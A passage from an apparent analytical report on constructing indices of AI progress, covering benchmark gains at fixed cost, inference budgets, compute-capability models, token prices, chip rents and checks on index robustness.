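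### Benchmark progress at a fixed price

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much of the progress on three benchmarks went with higher spending. Using the data behind their price trends, they fitted two regressions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logit}(\text{score}) &= \alpha + \beta_t\, t, \\
\text{logit}(\text{score}) &= \alpha + \beta_t^{\text{cost}}\, t + \beta_p \log(\text{cost of running the benchmark}).
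\end{aligned}$$

The coefficient $\beta_t$ is the yearly gain in log odds, and $\beta_t^{\text{cost}}$ is the yearly gain among models that cost the same to run. The results below cover models on the price-performance frontier.

| | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data points | 53 | 13 | 42 |
| Yearly gain in log odds | 1.30 | 1.10 | 2.60 |
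| Yearly gain at fixed cost | 0.68 | 0.89 | 2.20 |
| Share of the gain that goes with higher spending | 48% | 19% | 15% |
| Gain from ten times the spending | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.50 |
| Implied yearly growth in cost | 12-fold | about 2-fold | about 2-fold |

On GPQA Diamond, a model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year on the ordinary trend and 66% with cost held fixed. The best score available under a low price cap had roughly stopped rising. On AIME, holding cost fixed makes little difference. The SWE-bench estimates are too imprecise to conclude much from, since the standard error of the yearly gain is half the gain.

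The last two rows suggest why the tasks differ. (They assume base-10 logs, the only base that reconciles these coefficients with the price declines that Gundlach and colleagues report elsewhere.) Extra spending helped most on AIME, but the cost of running the models there only about doubled each year. Extra spending helped least on GPQA Diamond, but spending rose far more. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and software engineering gained more from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward that doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

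An index builder who repeats this exercise needs data on cheap models as well as record-setting ones. A regression on only the five models that set AIME records implies that higher spending lowers scores, which is presumably wrong. Records get more expensive over time, so with five data points the regression can't separate the effect of cost from that of date.

Even with more data, the estimated fall in cost depends on which variable is on the left of the regression. With the score on the left, the coefficients for GPQA Diamond imply that the cost of a fixed score fell by $0.68/0.57 = 1.2$ factors of ten a year, or about 16-fold. Gundlach and colleagues put cost on the left and estimated a 5.3-fold fall a year for the same models. Each regression attributes the scatter to the variable on its left, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

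### What a spending cap hides

Holding cost fixed at a low level can hide what newer models do with larger budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave AI models budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual on benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and also drew on two sets of cybersecurity tests. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many academic fields). Newer models usually did better at large budgets, so a small fixed budget may understate progress more each year.

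Most of these researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has also measured how much the token cap changes the trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, defined here as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. At the current frontier, the horizon is about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

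This fits the GPQA Diamond result, where progress at fixed cost was about half as fast as usual. Both results show that progress is slower when spending is tightly limited and that the effect depends on the task. AISI found that on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. It suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work.

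AISI says that without a low token cap, success rates on its hacking tasks are too high for it to calculate time horizons. The cap also makes models comparable, but it understates what they can do. A cap in dollars would probably suit a progress index better than one in tokens, since a fixed sum buys more tokens as prices fall.

### Cost compared with human labour

Another option is to let spending rise but compare it with the cost of human labour. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) defines human-relative cost as the cost of reaching a score with human labour divided by the cost of reaching it with an AI agent. Unlike the time horizon, this ratio still works when agents beat people at every budget.

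A rough calculation shows why an agent's cost relative to the human cost can give a different picture from the rising cost of records. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly as the human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0. METR's time horizon has grown 6.9-fold a year since 2023, so the tokens needed for a task at the horizon should grow 3.9- to 6.9-fold a year. At constant token prices, the agent's cost would grow at the same rate, which is within the 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in the cost of record performance that Gundlach and colleagues found. But the human cost of a task at the horizon also grows 6.9-fold a year, so the agent's cost as a share of the human cost stays the same or falls by up to 44% a year. Any fall in token prices would lower that share further.

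This is consistent with the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), in which METR's Rein said that running agents was still much cheaper than paying people, although he expected very long tasks to become expensive. The calculation uses the cheapest successful runs, so typical costs are higher, and the relationship may not hold for work that takes weeks.

The comparison looks much less favourable to AI on open-ended research problems. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that people spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up. It then ran six agents, spending more than $10,000 in all, to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human and AI effort achieve the same progress. On smaller budgets, agents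 achieve more than people for the same money.

The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up on a second check. The later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains and then stalled. The newer generation was therefore clearly better at small budgets, but at budgets of tens of thousands of dollars, people would still have been the better investment.

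Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90% of the cost of most of these runs, and tokens for the rest, so a 90% fall in token prices would have cut the total by only 9 to 27%. A price index based on tokens is therefore a poor measure of the cost of this kind of work, and an index meant to track that cost has to include the price of chips.

### Compute as the driver of capability

The argument over compute depends on how closely capability follows it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the two grow in proportion. It starts from two equations:

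$$Y = F(A C), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

The time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by $A$, the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve as developers spend compute on experiments, $E$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic quality ends up growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Suppose also that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, and that multiplying $AC$ by some factor $k$ always multiplies the horizon by $k^{\gamma}$. Then

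$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of compute}.$$

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.454 for $\gamma$ and a published estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. That fits their data for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

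Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant $\gamma$ on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The fit flattened somewhat at the top. They describe the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

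The most debatable assumption is that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. The second equation includes neither human researchers' labour nor AI labour. The assumption therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without more compute. If human researchers were added, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but adding AI researchers could change the result a great deal.

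Whitfill and colleagues estimated how a slowdown might affect AI progress using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the compute trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the returns to compute diminish as the flattening suggests, the delays are longer, and even the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

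The model assumes that the time horizon grows at a constant rate, which later data don't fit well. METR's updated estimates give a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 131 days since 2023, or log growth rates of 1.29 and 1.93 a year. With a multiplier of 0.89, compute would have had to grow almost ninefold a year to produce the faster rate, but training compute has grown only about fivefold a year. Either the relationship between compute and the time horizon changed, or something else, such as heavier spending on inference, sped up the trend.

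### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Compute and algorithms can substitute for each other, so an index that includes compute needs an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues distinguish the fall in training compute needed for a given capability from the rise in capability at a given amount of compute. Estimates of the fall in compute vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study. The estimates probably differ partly because some include only the first stage of training, while others also count gains from training new models on the output of older ones.

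*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates. One came from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations.

| What falls | Period | Fall per year | In logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for a fixed GPQA Diamond score, open-weight models | 2024 to 2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.17 |
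| Training compute for fixed language-model performance | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 0.99 |
| Training compute for fixed image-recognition performance | about a decade from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 |
| Training compute, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 2012 to 2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.09 |

The last row is the most relevant to the question of compute. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two innovations account for 88% of the measured gains, in logs: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains at larger scale. Most of the apparently steady algorithmic progress may therefore result from growing compute, and would slow if compute growth slowed. An index that drops compute but keeps algorithmic efficiency still includes compute indirectly.

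Tadepalli uses these estimates to ask whether AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed amount of compute. In the model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. The slower of the two determines the pace. Rapid efficiency gains don't help for long if people still have to do essential tasks, and wider capability doesn't help much if the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

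In the central calibration, capability progress is 3.45 times as fast as acceleration requires, but efficiency progress is only 1.07 times as fast. Both are fast enough in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency progress is the slower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli says the 49% is not a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

This is a good argument for keeping inference efficiency in any set of measures meant to warn of such an acceleration, and it is also an argument against averaging efficiency with capability. With equal weights, a capability ratio of 3.45 and an efficiency ratio of 1.07 average 2.26, which looks comfortably above the bar. The average would stay above 2 even if efficiency progress fell well below the bar.

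Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI labour and let experiment compute limit progress, while Tadepalli studies AI labour and leaves out experiment compute. Neither result shows how the two limits interact, and an indicator builder who relies on either one should say so.

Another option is to combine compute with efficiency and leave out capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models effective inference compute as $M = A_I K$, where $K$ is raw inference compute and $A_I$ is inference efficiency. The two add up in natural logs, so equal weights follow from the definition. Epoch AI's estimate of agentic capacity grew by 1.53 a year, and better algorithms add 1.17 (first row of the table). The total is 2.70, or about 15-fold a year. This is a rough estimate of how much more AI work the world's chips could do at a fixed level of performance, because the two growth rates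 cover different periods and developers also use many of the chips for training.

### Should compute stay in the basket?

The case for leaving compute out is strongest if Whitfill and colleagues are right that capability growth is always 0.89 times compute growth. The compute series would then add no information about the trend, and including it would only change the scale of the index. If they are wrong, including compute leads to the double counting described earlier and gives better methods too little weight.

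Chip rents also have the sign problem described earlier, since a rise caused by demand for more useful AI would lower the index.

Keeping compute in the composite could give early warning of a slowdown. Rein said that growing compute may simply be the cause of the time-horizon trend, which could then end if nobody can pay for ever larger data centers. Developers buy chips well before they release the models trained on them, although the delay in Epoch AI's chip-stock estimates would shorten the warning somewhat.

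Compute growth is also easier to measure than capability growth. If compute growth halved and the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index slowed from 14 points a year to 7, the frontier would be 3.5 points below its old path after six months. The 90% interval for a single leading model is about 6.5 points wide, so most observers would probably need about a year to be confident that progress had slowed. Halving the yearly growth of agentic capacity would lower it by 0.76 in natural logs, while Epoch AI's interval for that growth, 4.2- to 5.1-fold, is only about 0.2 wide.

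Averaging compute with capability would remove most of its value as an early warning. With a weight of 0.3 on training compute and 0.7 on capability, a halving of compute growth would lower the growth of the index from 1.84 to 1.60, before any effect on capability. Readers could easily mistake that for ordinary variation. Compute is more useful as a warning if the publisher shows it as a separate series beside the capability index.

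### Applying the tests to each component

The earlier bias formula gives the bias from each exclusion. As an example, an index could put a weight of 0.3 on one cost or compute component and 0.7 on capability. Capability grows by 1.94 a year in logs when ECI points are converted to time horizons.

| Component | Growth per year (logs, signs aligned) | Path so far | Change in index growth if dropped |
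|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of a fixed score | 2.56 | Persistent fall, slower for older scores | -0.19 |
| Hedonic price index | 0.51 | Half the fall in two months, no reversal | +0.43 |
| Posted prices of existing models | 0.07 | Almost flat | +0.56 |
| Training compute | 1.61 | Steady growth since 2020 | +0.10 |
| Chip stock, agentic capacity | 1.53 | One yearly change | +0.12 |
| Chip rents | 0.36 before 2026 | Long fall, then a sharp rise | +0.47 |

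Dropping inference cost makes the composite index grow more slowly if the builder had measured that cost with the price frontier, and faster if they had used a hedonic or matched-model price index. Whether the omission hides or exaggerates progress therefore depends on which price index belongs in the basket.

The results also depend on the exchange rate between capability and price. Capability in Zhu's data grew by 0.58 a year when valued at market prices, instead of 1.94. With this valuation, dropping the hedonic index changes growth by only 0.02, because the two components count nearly the same gains.

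How long exclusion helps depends heavily on this choice. By the earlier rule, the longest window over which it helps is $s^2/(m-n)^2$. If the hedonic index had fallen evenly apart from its two jumps, its yearly standard deviation $s$ would be about 0.19. With that volatility, excluding the index helps only over windows shorter than about six days if capability grows at 1.94, but over windows of up to about seven years if capability grows at 0.58.

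The earlier test on growth rates would classify both jumps as temporary, although prices never went back up. Excluding inference cost as noise is a mistake in an index of what a given capability costs, because the data show a lasting fall, partly in steps. The exclusion is fine in an index of what the best model can do, provided the publisher reports how much was spent running the models on the tests.

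Volatility is an even weaker reason to exclude the quantity of compute, since training compute has grown steadily for years. Double counting, however, is a good reason to leave it out of a capability index.

Chip rents are the only component here that might reverse, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether they will. In early 2026, rents ended a four-month period about 0.38 above their old path. If that was a typical four-month shock, the yearly standard deviation is about 0.66, and excluding rents would help only over windows of up to two months. If it was a one-off shortage that will pass, it makes more sense to exclude rents, as core inflation excludes oil. One episode is too little data to tell a fat-tailed series from a new trend.

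None of the price series is long enough for the regressions that would normally answer this question. Zhu's covers 18 months, which allows only one independent forecast a year ahead. Gundlach and colleagues' covers 20 months, with only 13 data points for software repairs. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in agentic capacity compares only two dates. The time-horizon series goes back to 2019, but its growth rate changed partway through, so the more relevant part covers only about three years.

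## How a shock to one component moves the whole index

A shock to one component can move an index directly, through that component's weight, and indirectly, through other components that depend on it. Excluding the component removes only the direct effect. For example, chip rents left out of an index can still affect it if it includes the cost of producing tokens, because rent is part of that cost. If a component comes from a statistical model, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, new data on a few AI models can change every score when the builder refits the statistical model.

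### A rise in chip rents, step by step

Suppose an index has a weight of 0.2 on chip rents, 0.3 on token prices and 0.5 on capability, and chip rents rise 35% (0.300 in logs), as H100 rents did during 2026 according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If chips make up half the cost of producing a token and sellers pass the whole cost increase on to customers, token prices rise by $0.5 \times 0.300 = 0.150$. The index then falls by $0.2 \times 0.300 = 0.060$ directly and by $0.3 \times 0.150 = 0.045$ through token prices, or 0.105 in total.

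If the builder drops rents and rescales the other weights to sum to one, the weight on token prices rises from 0.3 to 0.375. The index still falls by $0.375 \times 0.150 = 0.056$, so excluding rents removes less than half of the shock's effect.

In general, let $r$ be the log rise in rents, $s$ the share of chips in the cost of a token, $\phi$ the pass-through, and $w_r$ and $w_p$ the weights on rents and token prices. Then

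$$\text{loss with rents} = (w_r + w_p\,\phi s)\,r, \qquad \text{loss without rents} = \frac{w_p\,\phi s}{1 - w_r}\,r.$$

| Pass-through | Direct loss | Indirect loss | Total loss | Loss if the index excludes rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Half | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Complete | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.056 |

The two losses also occur at different times. An on-demand rental index rises immediately, but token prices may take months to follow if sellers rent their chips on long contracts. A composite index without rents would therefore show little effect during the shock and slow down later, when readers may no longer connect the slowdown with rents.

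Rents can also affect capability. If developers have fixed training budgets, a 35% rise in rents cuts the compute they can buy by 0.300 in logs. With the 0.454 exponent that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, and no change in algorithms, their models' time horizon would be 0.136 lower in logs. If the index measures capability by time horizon, it falls by another $0.5 \times 0.136 = 0.068$, more than either of the other losses. This loss would appear only when those models come out, and it assumes that developers don't increase their budgets, although they have been doing so every year.

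### Hulten's theorem and when it fails

The economist Charles Hulten solved a similar problem for whole economies in 1978. Under Hulten's theorem, a small change in one producer's productivity changes the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to that producer's sales:

$$d\log \text{TFP} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d\log A_i.$$

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its sales divided by GDP. Sales include what the producer sells to other firms, so $\lambda_i$ accounts for indirect effects. In the example, the counterpart of $\lambda_i$ is the effective weight on chip rents, which is $0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, compared with a published weight of 0.2.

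The theorem is accurate only for small shocks. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the theorem predicts the same damage from the same loss of productivity. But a large shock to electricity would plausibly be much worse, because other producers can't easily do without it. As electricity gets scarcer, its share of spending rises, so a weight based on the old share is too low. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for the rise in oil's share during the 1970s, the estimated effect of the oil shocks on world output rose from 0.23% to 0.61%.

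The same correction applies to tokens, because a company that runs AI models can't replace chips with staff or office space. With fixed proportions, a 35% rise in rents raises the cost of a token from 1 to $0.5 \times 1.35 + 0.5 = 1.175$, or 0.161 in logs, which is close to the 0.150 above. For the H200, whose rent rose 160% during 2026, the simple calculation gives 0.478 and the exact one 0.588. An equal fall in log rents would lower the log cost by only 0.368, since chips would then make up less of the cost. A builder can get most of the correction by averaging chips' share of the cost before and after the shock (50% and 72% here), which gives 0.584.

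### From the price of a chip to the price of a task

What happens to customers also depends on how well sellers use the chips, how many tokens a task takes and how much sellers charge on top:

$$\text{price per task} = \frac{\text{chip-hour price}}{\text{tokens per chip-hour}} \times \text{tokens per task} \times \text{markup}.$$

The markup here is the price divided by the cost of the chips, so it covers other costs as well as profit. Suppose a chip rents for $2 and produces 4 million tokens an hour, a task takes 100,000 tokens, and the markup is 2. The chip cost is 5 cents per task and the price is 10 cents. If the rent rises 35%, the chip cost rises to 6.75 cents, and a seller who passes on exactly the extra cost charges 11.75 cents.

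In logs, the changes add up:

$$\Delta \log(\text{price per task}) = \Delta \log(\text{rent}) - \Delta \log(\text{throughput}) + \Delta \log(\text{tokens per task}) + \Delta \log(\text{markup}).$$

Throughput means tokens per chip-hour. In the example, the price rises by 0.161: rent adds 0.300, and the markup's fall from 2 to 1.74 subtracts 0.139. The markup falls even though the seller's profit per task is unchanged, so a falling markup isn't by itself evidence that sellers are absorbing higher costs.

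The throughput used to calculate cost per token has to be what chips actually produce. According to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), most published cost models divide the hourly price by the theoretical maximum throughput, and over 90% of the public cost calculators it surveyed take only the model's name and the number of tokens as inputs. A chip that is busy half the time costs twice as much per token as these cost models estimate. A surge in demand raises rents but probably also keeps chips busier, which could offset part of the rent increase before it reaches token prices.

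### Why token prices fell while rents rose in 2026

Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 rose over the year while two measures of token prices fell. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek news report on the same data, identifies the two measures as Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* and Ramp's measure of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. 董's *72%的Token消耗却仅占27%的支出* reports a third measure, the data company YipitData's estimates of the price customers effectively pay for tokens.

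| Measure | Period in 2026 | Change | In logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 rent (Asianet Newsable) | From January | +35% | +0.300 |
| Posted prices of existing models (Zhu) | January to July | About 0 | -0.003 |
| Posted prices at constant quality (Zhu) | January to July | +5% | +0.05 |
| Effective token price (董) | January to May | -6% | -0.06 |
| Price paid by American businesses (Roytburg) | March to September | -41% | -0.53 |
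| Usage-weighted token price (Silicon Data) | 14 to 21 November | -18% | -0.20 |

None of the token measures shows a clear rise like the 0.150 in the worked example. Zhu's constant-quality index rose slightly, but its interval runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. If the Ramp figure and the H100 rent describe the same chain, higher throughput and lower markups together must have taken off $0.53 + 0.300 = 0.83$, a factor of 2.3. The chain gives only this total, and although there is evidence for each possible cause, there isn't enough to say how much each contributed.

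Sellers' margins are the best-documented part. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That is 15% of revenue, compared with 88% a year earlier. If the cost of serving had risen 35%, Anthropic could have recovered the increase by raising prices about 5%, compared with about 31% a year earlier. The example's assumption that chips make up half the price of a token is therefore much too high for Anthropic in 2026, and the indirect effect of rents is correspondingly small.

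Anthropic also wasn't paying 2026 rents for most of its chips. The filing links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and its chips include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia's. Market rents mainly affect the capacity it adds at short notice. In the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of this more expensive short-term compute, its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The price per token that Ramp's customers paid Anthropic fell 22% between 1 August and early September, so Anthropic seems to have absorbed at least some of the higher cost through a lower margin.

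Phillips sees the gap between rents and token prices as a sign that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. Anthropic's figures up to June show the opposite for serving customers. The company's losses come mainly from research and training, so higher rents could still be a serious problem without affecting token prices.

Prices also reflect sellers' strategy. Tunguz (2026) argued in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* in May that AI companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight. By then Google had been raising its list prices, and the price of OpenAI's flagship model had fallen and then risen. In the summer OpenAI cut the price of its smaller GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and Phillips describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

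Pass-through is easier to see in the prices of servers rented by the hour. The cloud company Nebius raised the hourly price of dedicated inference servers by an average of 18% from October, according to customers' posts described in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Extends Gains After 5-Day Winning Streak* (2026). The price rose 16% for an H100 and 19% for an H200, although market rents for the two chips had risen 35% and 160%. Nebius exempted existing contracts. We can't calculate a pass-through rate because we don't know what Nebius charged in January, but the increases suggest that higher rents reach customers who pay by the hour.

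Efficiency may have risen by far more than rents. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* (2026) quotes a researcher at Eigen Labs who estimates that output per Nvidia cluster rose about 20-fold in 2026. In logs, that would be a rise of 3.0, ten times the rise in H100 rents. The estimate is weak evidence, because Eigen Labs runs a competing service and was explaining to its members why their earnings had fallen. But even a doubling of throughput (0.69 in logs) would more than cancel the rent increase.

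Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. It attributed both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency but didn't say how much came from each. On the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 cost more, at $3.69 per task compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). Both Fable results can be right because they cover different work. Anthropic had cut one of its token charges by 75%, but the newer model's answers and reasoning cost more.

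Changes in what customers buy can also cause large falls in the average price. 董 reports that open-weight models handled 72% of the tokens on OpenRouter in one September week but received only 27% of the spending. An open-weight token therefore cost about a seventh as much as a closed one on average. If another 10% of all tokens moved from closed to open-weight models, the average price would fall 22% (0.25 in logs) without any seller changing a price. That would more than offset a rise of 0.150 caused by rents.

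Phillips attributes the fall in token prices partly to cheaper open-source models, but these can't directly explain much of Ramp's figure, because only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. Businesses on the platform did move towards cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Zhu's data are also consistent with a large role for switching before August, since the posted prices of existing models barely moved from January to July. However, Zhu's index counts every listing equally, so a price cut on one very popular model would barely change it.

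Switching is especially hard to separate from efficiency because smaller models usually produce more tokens per chip-hour. When customers move to them, average throughput rises even if no chip or program has improved. Switching is also hard to separate from pass-through in YipitData's price series. Effective prices fell 39% in the second half of 2025 but only 6% from January to May 2026, as rents were rising. The slowdown looks like pass-through of higher rents, but 董 attributes it to business customers using more of the expensive models.

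A builder who wants to measure pass-through should probably track the prices of individual open-weight models across many sellers. Each model stays the same, so switching between models can't change the result, and competition keeps markups relatively low. Price changes should then mostly reflect rents and throughput.

### New models as shocks

The large monthly falls in Zhu's quality-adjusted price index look like outliers too. But they came from new models and did not reverse.

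| Month | Change in log price | Share of the 18-month fall | Contribution of models already on sale | Share that disappears without that month's new releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | -0.15 | 20% | +0.002 | 57% |
| May 2025 | -0.10 | 14% | -0.001 | 86% |
| September 2025 | -0.23 | 29% | +0.001 | 100% |

A few cheap models caused most of these movements. Leaving out GPT-5 nano removes 43% of the September fall, and leaving out DeepSeek-R1 removes 34% of the February fall.

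Trimming these months would remove much of the trend. If a builder treated February and September 2025 as months with no change, the yearly fall would shrink from 0.51 to 0.26 in logs, or from 40% to 23%. Without May it would be 0.19, or 17%.

The decline lasts because a cheap new model normally stays on sale and nothing pushes the price of that capability up again. The index fell by 0.81 between February and December 2025 and rose by only 0.05 from January to July 2026. A series of one-time events makes up the trend, as with Wachter's repeated shortages of farm goods.

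A better approach is to keep the jumps and measure growth over a period that contains several of them. The result still depends on where the period starts and how growth is calculated. Zhu's yearly rate drops from 0.51 to 0.43 if the series starts in February 2025, which leaves out that month's fall, and rises to 0.58 with a straight line fitted to all the months. Someone looking only at the first seven months of 2026 would conclude that prices had stopped falling. That might be true, or there may have been no release like GPT-5 nano in those months.

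Some shocks from models entering an index are partly artificial, though. Of the fifteen models that entered Zhu's index in February 2025, seven were new releases and eight were older models that previously had no prices in the dataset. Leaving out the seven new releases removes only 57% of the movement, and the rest may partly reflect better coverage of older models.

### A change of data source that looked like a price fall

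The first version of Zhu's paper reported a yearly fall of 0.73, not 0.51. The difference comes from August 2026, for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of the archived pages used for every earlier month. The two yearly rates imply that the index fell by about 0.39 (32%) that month, far more than in any month with a real release.

The live pages included many listings that the archive had missed. Of the 295 listings in July's index, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings were new. But many of the same models already had prices in July under different listings. For the 203 models with a price in both months, the median price change was zero, and 72% kept the same price.

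A fall in the index isn't necessarily artificial when prices for existing models stay the same, since those prices barely moved in September 2025 either. Turnover in the sample is a much better warning sign. In September 2025, 25 models entered the index, and the fall disappears if the new releases are excluded. In August 2026 nearly the whole sample changed, leaving no stable group to compare the new models with.

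Zhu had set a rule in advance for deciding whether to keep August, based on the release dates of the models that were new to the dataset. The older ones among them accounted for only 12% of the movement, so under the rule August stayed in. After seeing the data, Zhu set the rule aside, judging that it tested for the wrong problem, and published the results with and without August. A builder can avoid this choice by collecting prices from both sources for at least one month and joining the two series with an overlap splice. A builder could also hold back any monthly figure when fewer than, say, half of the listings appear in both that month and the one before.

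### When one refit moves every score

Epoch AI warns that refitting its Capabilities Index may shift the scores of models whose own data have not changed. A new estimate for one of the two anchor models shifts all the other scores. Suppose new benchmark results raise the estimate for GPT-5 by the equivalent of 1.2 ECI points. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the rest of the scale shrinks and a leading model drops from 163 to 161.1, which is equivalent to about seven weeks of progress at the frontier.

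The effect of this drop depends on whether the builder mixes old and new scores. With a weight of 0.5 on capability and the earlier conversion of ECI points into time horizons, the drop lowers the composite by 0.13, more than the 35% rise in chip rents did in the example above. A builder who adds the new score to saved old scores would publish this as a sudden setback. Recomputing the whole history from the new fit avoids the break, but the slower measured trend lowers the composite's yearly growth by 0.055. Published growth rates should therefore always compare two dates from the same fit, and the publisher should report separately how much the latest refit changed past growth.

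Choosing the wrong anchor has a similar effect. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, and Todd notes that it set a newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 instead of the original, which made its scores too high. Suppose the newer release belongs at 133 and GPT-5 stays at 150. The 17 points between them become 20, which stretches the scale, and a model that belongs at 159 gets 160.6. The error grows with distance above GPT-5, so the newest models appear to pull away from the trend. Todd was trying to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview marked an acceleration, and correcting the anchor would bring its estimated score of about 161 closer to the existing trend.

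## Checking an index before relying on it

One wrongly chosen anchor made Claude Mythos Preview look further above the trend than it was. Builders can catch many errors like this before they publish. The easiest checks need only the index's own data, while others need outside evidence or simulations.

### Vary the weights and drop components one at a time

Suppose an index gives equal weights to capability, affordability (the inverse of price) and compute. Yearly log growth is as follows:

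| What the index contains | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 1.00 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| Affordability alone | 1.50 | 0.90 | -0.60 |
| Compute alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All three | 1.17 | 1.13 | -0.03 |
| Without capability | 1.25 | 0.95 | -0.30 |
| Without affordability | 1.00 | 1.25 | +0.25 |
| Without compute | 1.25 | 1.20 | -0.05 |

The full index looks steady only because faster capability growth and slower price declines nearly cancel. The progress it shows slows sharply if capability is dropped and speeds up if affordability is dropped.

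Varying the weights shows the same problem. The change in the index's growth is 0.5 times the weight on capability minus 0.6 times the weight on affordability, so the index speeds up whenever capability has more than 1.2 times the weight of affordability. If the builder draws weights at random, with every combination equally likely, the index speeds up in 45% of the draws and slows down in the rest. When a finding changes sign this easily, the builder should publish the growth of each component and make no claim about the overall pace.

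Dropping one benchmark at a time is a weak test of a capability scale that contains ten similar ones, because the other nine keep the result from changing much. Dropping whole groups, such as all the mathematics tests, is a better test. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in their method, although the questions are the same. A builder can check for this by merging closely related benchmarks and refitting.

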